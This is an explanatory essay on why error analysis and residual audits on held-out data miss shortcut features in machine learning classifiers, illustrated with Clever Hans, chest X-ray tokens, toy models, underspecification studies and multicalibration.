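# Why error analysis on held-out data misses shortcuts that raise test accuracy

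## Shortcuts, held-out tests and error analysis

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gets the right answers from a cue that its makers did not intend, and goes wrong when that cue is missing or no longer indicates the answer. The classic illustration is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and none of the thousands of people who watched, including professional trick trainers, caught a signal. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described showing Hans cards with numerals on them, sometimes with a questioner who knew the number and sometimes with nobody present able to see it. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. In tests with large blinders, he got 89% right when he could see the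 questioner and 6% when he could not. Hans was responding to a head movement. People unknowingly leaned slightly forward after asking a question, then gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when the taps reached the right number.

More of the usual exhibitions would not have settled how Hans got his answers. The questioner normally knew the answer and stood where Hans could see him, so the cue and the right answer came together, and each new show only added more successes. Pfungst judged observation under ordinary conditions "quite insufficient" for choosing between the possible explanations. The routine test of a machine learning model has much the same weakness.

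### Overfitting and shortcut learning

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, for instance a chest X-ray to "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers usually build one by collecting examples, each with its correct answer (the label), and running a learning algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. The source of those examples, with all its regularities, wanted or not, is called the training distribution. For chest X-rays, these regularities include which hospitals sent scans, what machines they own, how their technicians work, and who their patients are.

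Before training starts, the developer normally splits the examples at random and holds one part back. These held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data but are not used for training, and the model's accuracy on them is the standard measure of success. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, distinguish a development set, which guides design decisions, from an evaluation set, which the developer ideally leaves untouched until the end. A developer who picks the best of fifty models on some data will overestimate its accuracy if they measure it on the same data. A separate evaluation set prevents this error, but it does not correct for a quirk that all the sets share.

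Held-out data expose overfitting well. A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training sample. Suppose one training scan has a scratch in the corner and comes from a patient who happens to have pneumonia. A model that memorises "scratch means pneumonia" gets that scan right but does no better on new scans, where scratches and pneumonia are unrelated. When a model learns many such accidents, its accuracy is visibly higher on the training data than on held-out data.

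Shortcut learning leaves no gap between training and held-out accuracy. Ferrer and colleagues describe medical speech datasets whose creators recorded patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another. The room's acoustics then predict the diagnosis throughout the dataset, so a model that has learned to recognise the room will also score well on held-out recordings. It will score badly on recordings from a clinic that records everyone at the same microphone.

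In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also solve a held-out set from the same source, so no one can tell from a high score there which rule the network learned. When the researchers placed the shapes elsewhere, accuracy fell to chance because the network had learned position.

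Shape was the intended feature in that experiment. An intended feature is one that the developer wants the model to use because it should keep predicting the label wherever the model is used. A shortcut, which many papers call a spurious feature, is a feature that predicts the label in the training distribution but can't be relied on to do so in use. Geirhos and colleagues also use "shortcut" for the decision rule. A counterexample is a case in which the shortcut points to the wrong label, such as a star at the top left.

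Some of the literature does not clearly distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, quote papers that define a spurious correlation as one that holds in the training data but not in the test data. This definition describes overfitting if the test data are a random portion of the original collection, and it describes a shortcut only if they come from somewhere else.

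A feature can correlate with the label without the model using it. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, imagine a collection of bird photographs in which every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. The signature predicts the label perfectly, but the data alone can't show whether a given model uses it. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, says that an attribute *a* has a spurious correlation with a label *y* when P(*y* | *a*) differs from P(*y*), that is, when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. (Taken literally, this covers intended features too.) The trained model may use only some of the attributes that meet this definition. Its reliance on a feature is the degree to which changing that feature, with everything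 else left alone, changes its output. Pfungst measured correlation when he noted how often a head jerk accompanied a correct answer, and reliance when he used blinders.

### Looking for patterns in the mistakes

Accuracy doesn't show how a model's mistakes are distributed. A model that is right 90% of the time may make mistakes evenly across all kinds of input, or make nearly all of them on one kind. Error analysis is the search for such patterns in a model's mistakes on labelled data. It comes in two forms.

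The more familiar form looks for error slices. An error slice is a group of examples that share some describable property and on which the model errs unusually often. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, give the example of a vision system for a self-driving car that misses stop signs in snow. To make "unusually often" exact, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires the average loss within the slice to exceed the average loss over all the data by more than a chosen margin ε:

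E[loss | slice] > E[loss] + ε

Loss is a penalty for each prediction. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. With 10% errors overall and a margin of 20 percentage points, a snowy slice with 40% errors qualifies, but one with 25% does not. Analysts search held-out data because a modern network often fits its training examples almost perfectly, leaving hardly any mistakes there to study.

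A slice locates errors without explaining them. Pfungst, for example, noted that Hans's answers grew less accurate toward evening. That pattern fits a horse that needs light to see its questioner about as well as it fits a tired horse. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats automated slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses, which someone then checks on further examples.

The second form uses residuals. Most classifiers output a probability, and the residual for an example is the label (1 or 0) minus that probability. If the model predicts 0.8 for pneumonia, the residual is 0.2 for a patient who has it and −0.8 for a healthy patient. Residuals in a group average zero if the model's probabilities are right on average for that group, so a nonzero average means the model has missed something.

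Residuals can reveal a fault that a count of mistakes would miss. Suppose 90 of 100 patients are ill and the model gives each of the 100 a 0.7 probability of illness. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies all 100 as ill and is wrong about 10, which may be no worse than its usual error rate. But the average residual is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the model systematically underestimates the risk in this group.

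Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, turned this idea into an audit. They train a second, simple learning algorithm, such as a decision tree, on a sample of labelled data to predict the first model's residuals from the inputs. (They define the residual as prediction minus label, which only flips the sign.) The model fails if this auditor finds a function *h* whose values rise and fall with the residuals, so that the average of *h* times the residual exceeds a small tolerance α. In their tests on image, medical and income data, correcting the model wherever the auditor found a pattern improved accuracy for minority groups, even though the auditor was not given group labels.

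Software that groups mistakes automatically and residual audits are appealing largely because neither needs a list of groups chosen in advance. The alternative is to write down the groups one worries about and measure accuracy on each. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, point out that collecting the right annotations for this requires a developer to foresee every relevant type of error. No developer can do that. The problems that error analysis finds can be serious. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, cite classifiers of skin lesions that did markedly worse on darker skin, which their training data underrepresented. Error analysis is a good tool for finding such faults, and its trouble with shortcuts is no reason to give it up. But both methods start from the gap between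 the model's outputs and the labels, and a shortcut that holds in the held-out data makes that gap smaller.

### What makes a feature spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is usually one without a causal link between the two quantities. Machine learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and recorded why each one treated a correlation as spurious, allowing more than one reason per paper. Only 12 papers (4%) appealed to causation. The most common reason, given in 126 papers (44%), was that the correlation would not carry over to new data. Papers also objected that the correlation was irrelevant to the task (104), that it was socially or ethically harmful (80), or that a person would not do the task that way (53). Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "rarely a property of the data itself" and mostly reflects what the developer or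 user wants.

If the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy, the water in the background is a shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues observe that somebody might instead want to sort the same photographs by habitat, and then the background is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is the spurious one.

A harder case is a model that Zech and colleagues reported on in 2018. It detected pneumonia in X-rays from several American hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. As Geirhos and colleagues explain, knowing the hospital and its rate of pneumonia was enough for reasonably good predictions with little information about the patient's lungs. Suppose the rates really do differ because one hospital takes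 in the sickest patients of its region, so that a third of its scans show pneumonia, compared with one in fifty at a suburban clinic. The token then tracks a real difference in risk, which raises the question of whether it is spurious.

The token is spurious under the causal definition, because moving it to another corner doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how networks represent concepts, uses a version of this test and counts a feature as spurious if it predicts a concept but isn't causally necessary for it. This definition has two problems. The first is that it rules out some features that predict reliably. Bell and Wang mention the brightness of the night and the range of the tides, which rise and fall together because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, yet a forecaster could predict one from the other quite well. The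 second problem is the direction of causation. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) warns against instruments that appear in images mainly at certain stages of a disease, since they are implausible causes of the outcome. But the disease does cause the instruments to appear, because staff use them when the patient is sicker. The shadow on an X-ray is also an effect of pneumonia, and it is exactly what a radiologist looks for. A rule that admits only causes of the disease would therefore exclude the shadow, but admitting effects as well would let the instrument back in.

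If a shortcut is defined as a feature whose correlation with the label is unstable, whether the token is a shortcut depends on where the model will be used. The token isn't a shortcut in the hospitals that supplied the training data, because it will keep predicting pneumonia there as long as their patients stay much the same. It becomes one in a new hospital with its own tokens and its own rate of disease. The definition has to be limited to certain settings. Bell and Wang note that no correlation survives every conceivable change of setting, so requiring stability everywhere would make every feature spurious. They also found that papers seldom specify which settings they cover.

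The third standard, what a person would use, gives two answers depending on how one describes the feature. No radiologist diagnoses from a piece of metal, but for this model the metal token is a proxy for how common a disease is among the patients, which many doctors sensibly take into account. Human practice is also a doubtful upper limit in medicine, since the aim may be to improve on it, as Geirhos and colleagues remark.

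Of the three, stability relative to a stated use seems the most workable, and the earlier definition of a shortcut follows it. It settles the hospital case once somebody has said what the model is for. A health authority that wants to know how many beds each existing hospital will need can let the model use the token. A radiologist who wants a second opinion on the lungs should not, even in the same hospital, because the radiologist already knows the local rate of pneumonia and would be counting it twice. The token still predicts the disease there but gives the radiologist no new evidence, so the stated use has to include what the user already knows. Age and sex raise the same difficulty. Ferrer and colleagues point out that these may be genuinely linked to a disease, and recommend comparing any model that works from speech recordings with one that gets only the speaker's characteristics,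 to find out how much the recording adds.

This definition depends on a forecast about conditions where the model will be used, and the forecast can be wrong. It also means that the information that makes a feature a shortcut lies outside the dataset. Geirhos and colleagues say that no network could infer from their training pictures of stars and moons which rule its makers intended. An analyst who had only held-out pictures from the same source and the network's answers to them could not infer it either.

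## The argument and its first premise

The claim that error analysis misses shortcuts rests on four premises:

1. Using the shortcut lowers the model's expected error on the training distribution, that is, its error rate averaged over everything the distribution could produce.
2. The held-out data come from the training distribution.
3. Error analysis uses only the inputs, the labels and the model's outputs in the held-out data.
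4. Error analysis flags a group of examples only if the model's error there is unusually high.

The conclusion is that error analysis on held-out data will not flag the model's use of the shortcut. If the shortcut prevents mistakes on the training distribution, it also prevents them on held-out data from the same source, apart from chance differences between the samples. Error analysis examines only mistakes, so a feature that prevents them leaves less evidence to examine. Ferrer and colleagues warn developers of much the same problem when training and test sets are split from a single collection.

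The argument is not quite valid as stated, because a shortcut that lowers the average error can still raise the error in some group. It might prevent 100 mistakes among one kind of patient and cause 20 among another, and a search for error slices could find those 20. To be valid, the argument needs a stronger assumption about the model's outputs.

### Models with identical outputs

Suppose that model *f* uses the intended feature, that model *g* uses the shortcut, and that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x* the training distribution can produce. For each held-out example, error analysis has three things to work with: the input *x*, the label *y* and the model's output. Because the outputs are equal, *f* and *g* yield exactly the same list of triples:

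(*x*, *y*, *f*(*x*)) = (*x*, *y*, *g*(*x*))

Anything an analyst calculates from that list is therefore the same for both models. This includes the error rate (the share of triples in which the output differs from the label), error slices (subsets of the list where that share is high) and residuals (*y* − *f*(*x*)). Even an auditor that learns to predict residuals gets the same training data in both cases, so it finds the same pattern or none. More held-out data would make the list longer but would not distinguish the models.

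The proof covers residuals only if "output" means the predicted probability. Two models can put every patient in the same category and still differ in confidence, and therefore in their residuals. The proof doesn't apply to an analyst who examines the models' internals, since *f* and *g* may compute the same output in different ways.

The network that sorted stars and moons by position comes close to this situation, because sorting by shape would have put its held-out pictures in the same categories.

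This proof does not use the premise that the shortcut lowers error. It holds whether both models are right 60% of the time or 99% of the time. It assumes only that the held-out data come from the training distribution and that the analyst has nothing but inputs, labels and outputs.

### A shortcut that removes the errors

Error analysis can also fail when the two models' outputs differ. Suppose a model uses the shadow on the lung to classify 1,000 held-out chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia, and gets 900 right. Of its 100 mistakes, 60 are among the 150 scans in which the heart hides part of the affected area. The error rate in that slice is 40%, compared with 10% overall, so a slice search with a margin of 20 percentage points would flag it. The developer can then collect more scans of that kind.

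Suppose that a metal token in the corner of the image matches the diagnosis in every scan in the collection, and that a retrained model relies on the token. Its error is zero on every slice, so no slice has above-average error, and even the difficult scans appear to be solved. If the model is fully confident, every residual is zero as well. At a clinic where the token is unrelated to the diagnosis, this model would be right about half the time, while the model it replaced would still be right about 90% of the time if the shadows there were equally clear.

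A model that used the token only when the shadow was hard to read would get the same perfect score. A jump from 90% to 100% might rightly make an experienced developer suspicious, but the suspicion would come from knowing how hard the task is, since the new model made no mistakes to examine.

### When training prefers the shortcut

Few shortcuts are always right, so whether one lowers the error depends on how good the intended feature is. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns software that predicts how well an algorithm will perform on a given problem, includes a version of the first premise in its definition of a spurious feature. A feature is spurious if it carries information about the label that the intended feature lacks, and does so in training but not in use. For the X-rays, this means that two training scans with identical shadows but different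 tokens have different chances of showing pneumonia.

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out what follows in about the simplest setting possible. The label *Y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model gets two inputs, which are also +1 or −1: an intended feature *Z* and a shortcut *S*. Each sometimes disagrees with the label, independently of the other:

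P(*Z* = *Y*) = (1 + γ)/2  and  P(*S* = *Y*) = (1 + ρ)/2

Here γ and ρ are the correlations of the intended feature *Z* and the shortcut *S* with the label. A rule that outputs *Z* errs with probability (1 − γ)/2, and a rule that outputs *S* errs with probability (1 − ρ)/2. The shortcut rule therefore has the lower training error exactly when ρ exceeds γ.

In Li's main example, γ is 0.55 and ρ in training is 0.80, so the intended feature is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. Multiplying the probabilities gives four kinds of example:

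| | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature right | 69.75% | 7.75% |
| Intended feature wrong | 20.25% | 2.25% |

The two features disagree in 28% of examples, and the shortcut is right in nearly three-quarters of those. Switching to it corrects the prediction on 20.25% of all examples and makes it wrong on 7.75%, for a net gain of 12.5 percentage points. No combination of the two features does better than 90%, because any rule must match one of them when they disagree.

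Li proves that the switch also happens in logistic regression, a standard learning method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. With enough data and a penalty on large weights, it repeats *S* on all four possible inputs whenever ρ is greater than γ. For a learner that picks whichever of the two rules made fewer training mistakes, Li's bound implies that it picks the shortcut at least 99% of the time with these correlations, even with only 600 examples.

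How well the learned rule does elsewhere depends on the shortcut's correlation with the label there. Li tries a correlation of −0.30, at which the shortcut points to the wrong label more often than the right one and the rule errs on 65% of examples, and a correlation of 0.70, at which the rule errs on only 15%. The intended feature would err on 22.5% in both places, so the learned rule is harmful in the first and better than the rule its developer wanted in the second. The learned rule does worse than the intended feature when the correlation is below 0.55, and worse than a coin toss when it is below zero. Held-out data from the training distribution would show a 10% error rate wherever the model was to be used, so even an analyst who knew that the model used the shortcut could not tell from these data whether it would do harm.

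### Shortcuts that add no accuracy

The shortcuts discussed so far are learned because they raise accuracy. Networks also learn shortcuts that offer no gain in accuracy, which is a serious objection to the first premise. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that in many tasks the intended feature already determines the label. For example, a bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, and the water behind it adds no information once the body is known. Under the definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, the water would not even count as spurious. Classifiers trained on such pictures still come to depend on the background.

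Part of the explanation is that training usually minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, rather than the number of mistakes. Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from about 0.105 to 0.010, even though the answer was already right. A shortcut that usually agrees with the label can make the model more confident on most examples. In Li's model, when the intended feature is perfect, training still gives the shortcut some weight, but with the penalty on large weights it always gives the intended feature more. The classifier relies on both and makes no mistakes, whatever the shortcut's correlation with the label.

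Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, traced how this reliance builds up during training. Their simplest dataset has four kinds of point. The intended feature equals the label, and a spurious feature of the same size agrees with the label with probability *p*. At the start, every example affects the weights equally, so the weight on the spurious feature grows in proportion to *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. If *p* is 0.9, it grows 0.8 times as fast as the weight on the intended feature. Further training could make the spurious weight negligible relative to the intended one, but by then the loss is so small that each update barely changes the weights. The ratio of the spurious weight to the intended one shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time, so squaring the training time only halves the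 ratio.

The resulting classifier gets all four kinds of point right, but its reliance on the spurious feature could cause errors if that feature became stronger in use. Suppose the classifier gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.3 and the other feature a weight of 1. A spurious value of −1 lowers the score for a positive example from 1 to 0.7, which is still positive, but a value of −5 lowers it to −0.5 and changes the answer. To check that the mechanism also works in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced set of images in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the label, then copied the images where the two agreed until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Although this added no new images, networks trained on the enlarged set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

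A network may also rely on a shortcut because it is easy to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its "availability", meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. They made artificial datasets with two features and varied both properties. When each feature predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available than the other feature, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier for the same data would, even though it was right only 85% of the time. In a version with images, a standard vision network relied more on the colour of a large circle than on the colour of a small square, even when the square predicted the label better. This may help explain why networks so often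 rely on backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, rather than on the objects in front of them.

Error analysis can reveal some of these shortcuts. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always equalled the label. A second, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large as the first, and the other 298 were noise. Because the shortcut was so large, a small weight on it had a big effect. Training on log loss tends toward the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly by a comfortable margin. Here, that solution used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the noise in the rest. The classifier got every training example right, but on new examples it was about 90% accurate where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% accurate where it didn't.

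On held-out data from the training distribution, those figures imply an overall accuracy of about 84%, while the intended feature alone would have scored 100%. The shortcut therefore lowers ordinary test accuracy, and it leaves an error rate of about 70% in one group. In this case the first premise is false, and so is the conclusion. Puli and colleagues attribute the problem to training's preference for large margins, and they found that loss functions favouring equal margins reduced it. That preference is probably not the whole cause, because *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a mathematical analysis of how networks learn, shows that shortcuts can dominate a network's decisions even when margins are controlled.

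### Equal accuracy, different reliance

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) draws the distinction that the objection depends on. In what the paper calls a structural failure, the most accurate model for the training distribution has to use the shortcut. Its example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor's decision to mark a lesion may reflect information that isn't in the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would be less accurate. The first premise holds in this case.

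The other possibility is underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Some of these models rely on a shortcut much more than others, and which kind the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. D'Amour and colleagues would expect identically trained models to share the same defect if the failure is structural, whereas under underspecification the defect varies from one training run to the next.

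One of their case studies measured reliance on a gender stereotype in models that identify whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic called the customer because she had finished the repair", the context shows that "she" is the mechanic, but a model that associates mechanics with men may choose the customer. The researchers trained five copies of the language model BERT from different random seeds, then trained each copy on the pronoun task 20 times. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. They then swapped the gender of the pronoun in specially written sentences and recorded how much the models' answers changed for each profession. The correlation between these changes and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing only the seed produced a spread about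 as wide.

A model's accuracy was almost unrelated to its reliance on the stereotype. The rank correlation was 0.08, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Accurate models did not need to rely strongly on the stereotype, and a developer who chose the most accurate of the 100 would have been about as likely to get one that did as a developer who chose at random. In another case study, models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records relied on the time of day at which staff had ordered tests. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamps was equally accurate on held-out records.

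The same pattern appears in other kinds of model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random choices made during fine-tuning. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentences. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second and a model that relies on shared words will answer wrongly. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech recogniser with six random seeds. The word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings, but by 8.57 points on recordings from another collection.

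Models with equal accuracy can still give different outputs, however, and error analysis can examine some of those differences. Two models can choose different categories only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If each errs on 2% of examples, they disagree on at most 4%. The models that McCoy and colleagues trained erred on about 16%, so pairs of them could have disagreed on up to 32%, but they disagreed on 6.9%. Ordinary test data may therefore reveal some of the differences between such models. When D'Amour and colleagues compared ten skin-condition classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, accuracy within one skin-type group varied somewhat more than chance would explain, though they describe that result as exploratory.

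Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define underspecification by the size of the set of models that have low error on both training and validation data but give different answers outside the training distribution. They conclude that developers can't use accuracy on the original distribution to identify the model that will do best elsewhere without further assumptions. As validation error approaches zero, so does the possible disagreement between such models on the original distribution, and their categories there become nearly identical. Error analysis therefore provides the least information for telling the models apart when they are very accurate.

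### Shortcuts learned from a few examples

A shortcut can also be too rare to affect accuracy noticeably. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) cites earlier researchers' description of a face recogniser whose training data included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The recogniser became more likely to identify any picture with a pink background as Blair.

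Yang and colleagues tested how few examples such learning takes. They used three standard image collections with at least 50,000 training images each, and added a small mark or a patch of random noise to a few images of one class, such as the digit zero. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than a tenth. This measures reliance directly, because only the pattern changes. For the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered training images were enough to clearly raise the count in all three collections.

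Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed. For handwritten digits it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% in all the networks, including some trained with thousands of altered images. For pictures of clothing the range was wider, from 85.9% to 90.3%. A held-out set drawn with the pattern at its training frequency would not have helped much either. Three altered images in 60,000 is one in 20,000, so a random held-out set of 10,000 would probably contain none. If it did contain one, the pattern would indicate the correct class.

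The effect also occurs with the settings in ordinary photographs. Using a collection of photographs of objects in different settings, the researchers removed every training picture with one kind of setting, such as autumn scenery, and then put back ten pictures of a single type of object in that setting. In five of nine such trials, the network became significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for that type. Harm did not grow at the same pace as reliance, though, so a detectable shortcut is not always dangerous. When the team put the artificial patterns on all test images from the other classes, accuracy began to fall more steeply only once the training set contained about 10 to 100 altered images.

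### What invisibility requires

These cases call for a weaker first premise. A shortcut can escape error analysis without improving accuracy, as long as it leaves the model's errors and residuals no worse in any group that the analyst could pick out from the held-out data. The token that always matched the diagnosis meets this condition and also improves accuracy. A pattern on three images in 60,000 very nearly meets it without improving accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues' four-point classifier meets it only in part. It makes no mistakes, so a search for groups with many mistakes finds nothing, but it is less confident where the spurious feature disagrees with the label, so an audit of residuals could detect larger residuals there. The shortcut in Puli and colleagues' experiment doesn't meet the condition, because it leaves a group with a 70% error rate.

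An accuracy gain helps explain why models learn some shortcuts, and it gives developers a reason to keep them, but it isn't enough to hide them. In Li's example, the shortcut raises accuracy from 77.5% to 90%, but the 10% of held-out examples that the model still gets wrong are exactly the ones in which the shortcut points to the wrong label.

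## What residuals can and cannot show

Li's shortcut rule may have residuals that look fine despite its mistakes. If the classifier assigns 90% probability to each of its answers, and 90% of them are right, the residuals average zero. Because a shortcut predicts the label, a model tends to pass a residual audit if it uses the shortcut and fail if it doesn't.

### Least-squares regression

This effect is exact in least-squares regression, which predicts a quantity *y* by adding up weighted inputs and picks the weights that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. At the minimum, no small change to a weight can lower that sum. For the weight on an input *x*, this condition works out as

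Σ *x*ᵢ*e*ᵢ = 0

where *e*ᵢ is the residual for example *i*. If the regression also has a constant term, the residuals themselves add up to zero, and together the two facts make the residuals uncorrelated with every input in the regression. This holds for any input, sensible or not. An analyst could add the day of the week, or the metal token on an X-ray, and the new residuals would be uncorrelated with that as well. On held-out data from the same distribution, the correlation is close to zero rather than exactly zero. A plot of the residuals may still reveal a curve that a straight line missed, but the lack of correlation is no evidence that the input belongs in the model.

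Economists face this problem whenever they want to know what effect a variable has, and not only what it predicts. The textbook chapter *Instrumental Variables* gives the example of regressing wages on education. Able people may both study longer and earn more, in which case the regression's weight on education includes part of the effect of ability. That weight is the best one for predicting wages, but it misstates how much an extra year of school would raise them. The residuals do not reveal the error, because they are uncorrelated with education by construction.

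Least squares gives an estimated wage gain of about 7% per year of education for 3,010 young men surveyed in 1976. The economist David Card also estimated the gain using only the differences in education associated with whether each man grew up in a county with a four-year college. This method gives about 13%. Its standard error is 5 percentage points, so the two estimates may not conflict, but comparing them required the extra data on colleges.

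### An audit that favours the shortcut

The same thing happens in classification. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, a paper on learning features that stay reliable from one setting to another, describe a dataset with a label *Y* and two features, here called *A* and *B*. All three are 0 or 1, and the label is 1 half the time. *A* matches the label in 75% of cases and *B* in 85%:

| | *B* right | *B* wrong |
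|---|---|---|
| *A* right | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| *A* wrong | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Suppose for now that *A* is the intended feature, *B* is a shortcut, and the developer's model uses only *A*. Its best predictions are probabilities of 0.75 when *A* is 1 and 0.25 when *A* is 0. The squared loss (the average squared residual) is 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875.

An auditor now tests the residuals against a function *c* of the input that is +1 when *B* is 1 and −1 when *B* is 0. Among examples with *B* = 1, 85% have label 1, but the model's average prediction is 58.75%, so the mean residual is 0.2625. Among examples with *B* = 0, the mean residual is −0.2625. The average of *c* times the residual, called β, is therefore 0.2625.

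A general result turns this number into a promise of improvement. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, use it as a lemma and credit it to earlier work. Take any model *f* and any auditing function *c* with values between −1 and 1, calculate β, and add β*c* to the model's predictions. The average squared residual becomes

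E[(*y* − *f* − β*c*)²] = E[(*y* − *f*)²] − 2β E[*c*(*y* − *f*)] + β² E[*c*²]

The middle term equals −2β², since E[*c*(*y* − *f*)] is β by definition. The last term is at most β², since |*c*| never exceeds 1. The squared loss therefore falls by at least β². Moving any new predictions above 1 or below 0 to the nearest limit only brings them closer to the label.

In the example, β² is about 0.069, so adding *B* lowers the loss from 0.1875 to at most 0.119. The best possible model with both features has a loss of 0.109. Its predictions are simply the frequencies of *Y* = 1 in the four groups that *A* and *B* define:

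| | *B* = 1 | *B* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *A* = 1 | 94.4% | 34.6% |
| *A* = 0 | 65.4% | 5.6% |

Each prediction equals the actual frequency in its group, so the mean residual is zero in all four groups, and no auditing function based on *A* and *B* can detect a systematic error. Least-squares regression on the two features gives exactly these predictions here, starting from 0.5 and adding or subtracting 0.145 for *A* and 0.299 for *B*. The model therefore relies about twice as heavily on the shortcut, *B*, as on the intended feature, *A*, yet its residuals are uncorrelated with both.

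An analyst who trusted the audit would have added the shortcut and then found no flaws in the resulting model. The audit would have treated *A* the same way. If the developer had started with a model on *B* alone, with a loss of about 0.128, the residuals would have correlated with *A* at about 0.13, and adding *A* would have cut the loss to about 0.111. This is useful if *B* is a shortcut, because it reveals a neglected intended feature. But the analyst would still have kept *B* alongside *A*, having seen no reason in the residuals to remove it.

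### Why good models have little left to find

The lemma also limits what an audit can find in a model that is already good. If no correction of this kind could lower the squared loss by more than ε, then β can't exceed √ε. For example, if such corrections could lower the loss by at most 0.0001, the residuals contain no correlation stronger than 0.01.

A model is multicalibrated if it passes this test for every auditing function in some chosen collection, up to a tolerance γ:

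|E[*c*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) · (*y* − *f*(*x*))]| ≤ γ

The auditing function may depend on the model's prediction as well as the input, whereas in the weaker multiaccuracy audit of Kim, Ghorbani and Zou it depends on the input alone. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) and proved that an algorithm can learn such a model from labelled samples. By the lemma, each correction that is still needed cuts the squared loss by more than γ². Since that loss lies between 0 and 1, repeated corrections must end, and a tolerance of γ = 0.05 allows fewer than 400 of them.

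Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also point out that the true probabilities of the label pass every audit of this kind. This is the main problem with using such audits to find shortcuts, because the true probabilities on the training distribution include everything the shortcut contributes there. In the example, they are the four frequencies in the table above, so a model that approaches the ideal of multicalibration also approaches full use of *B*.

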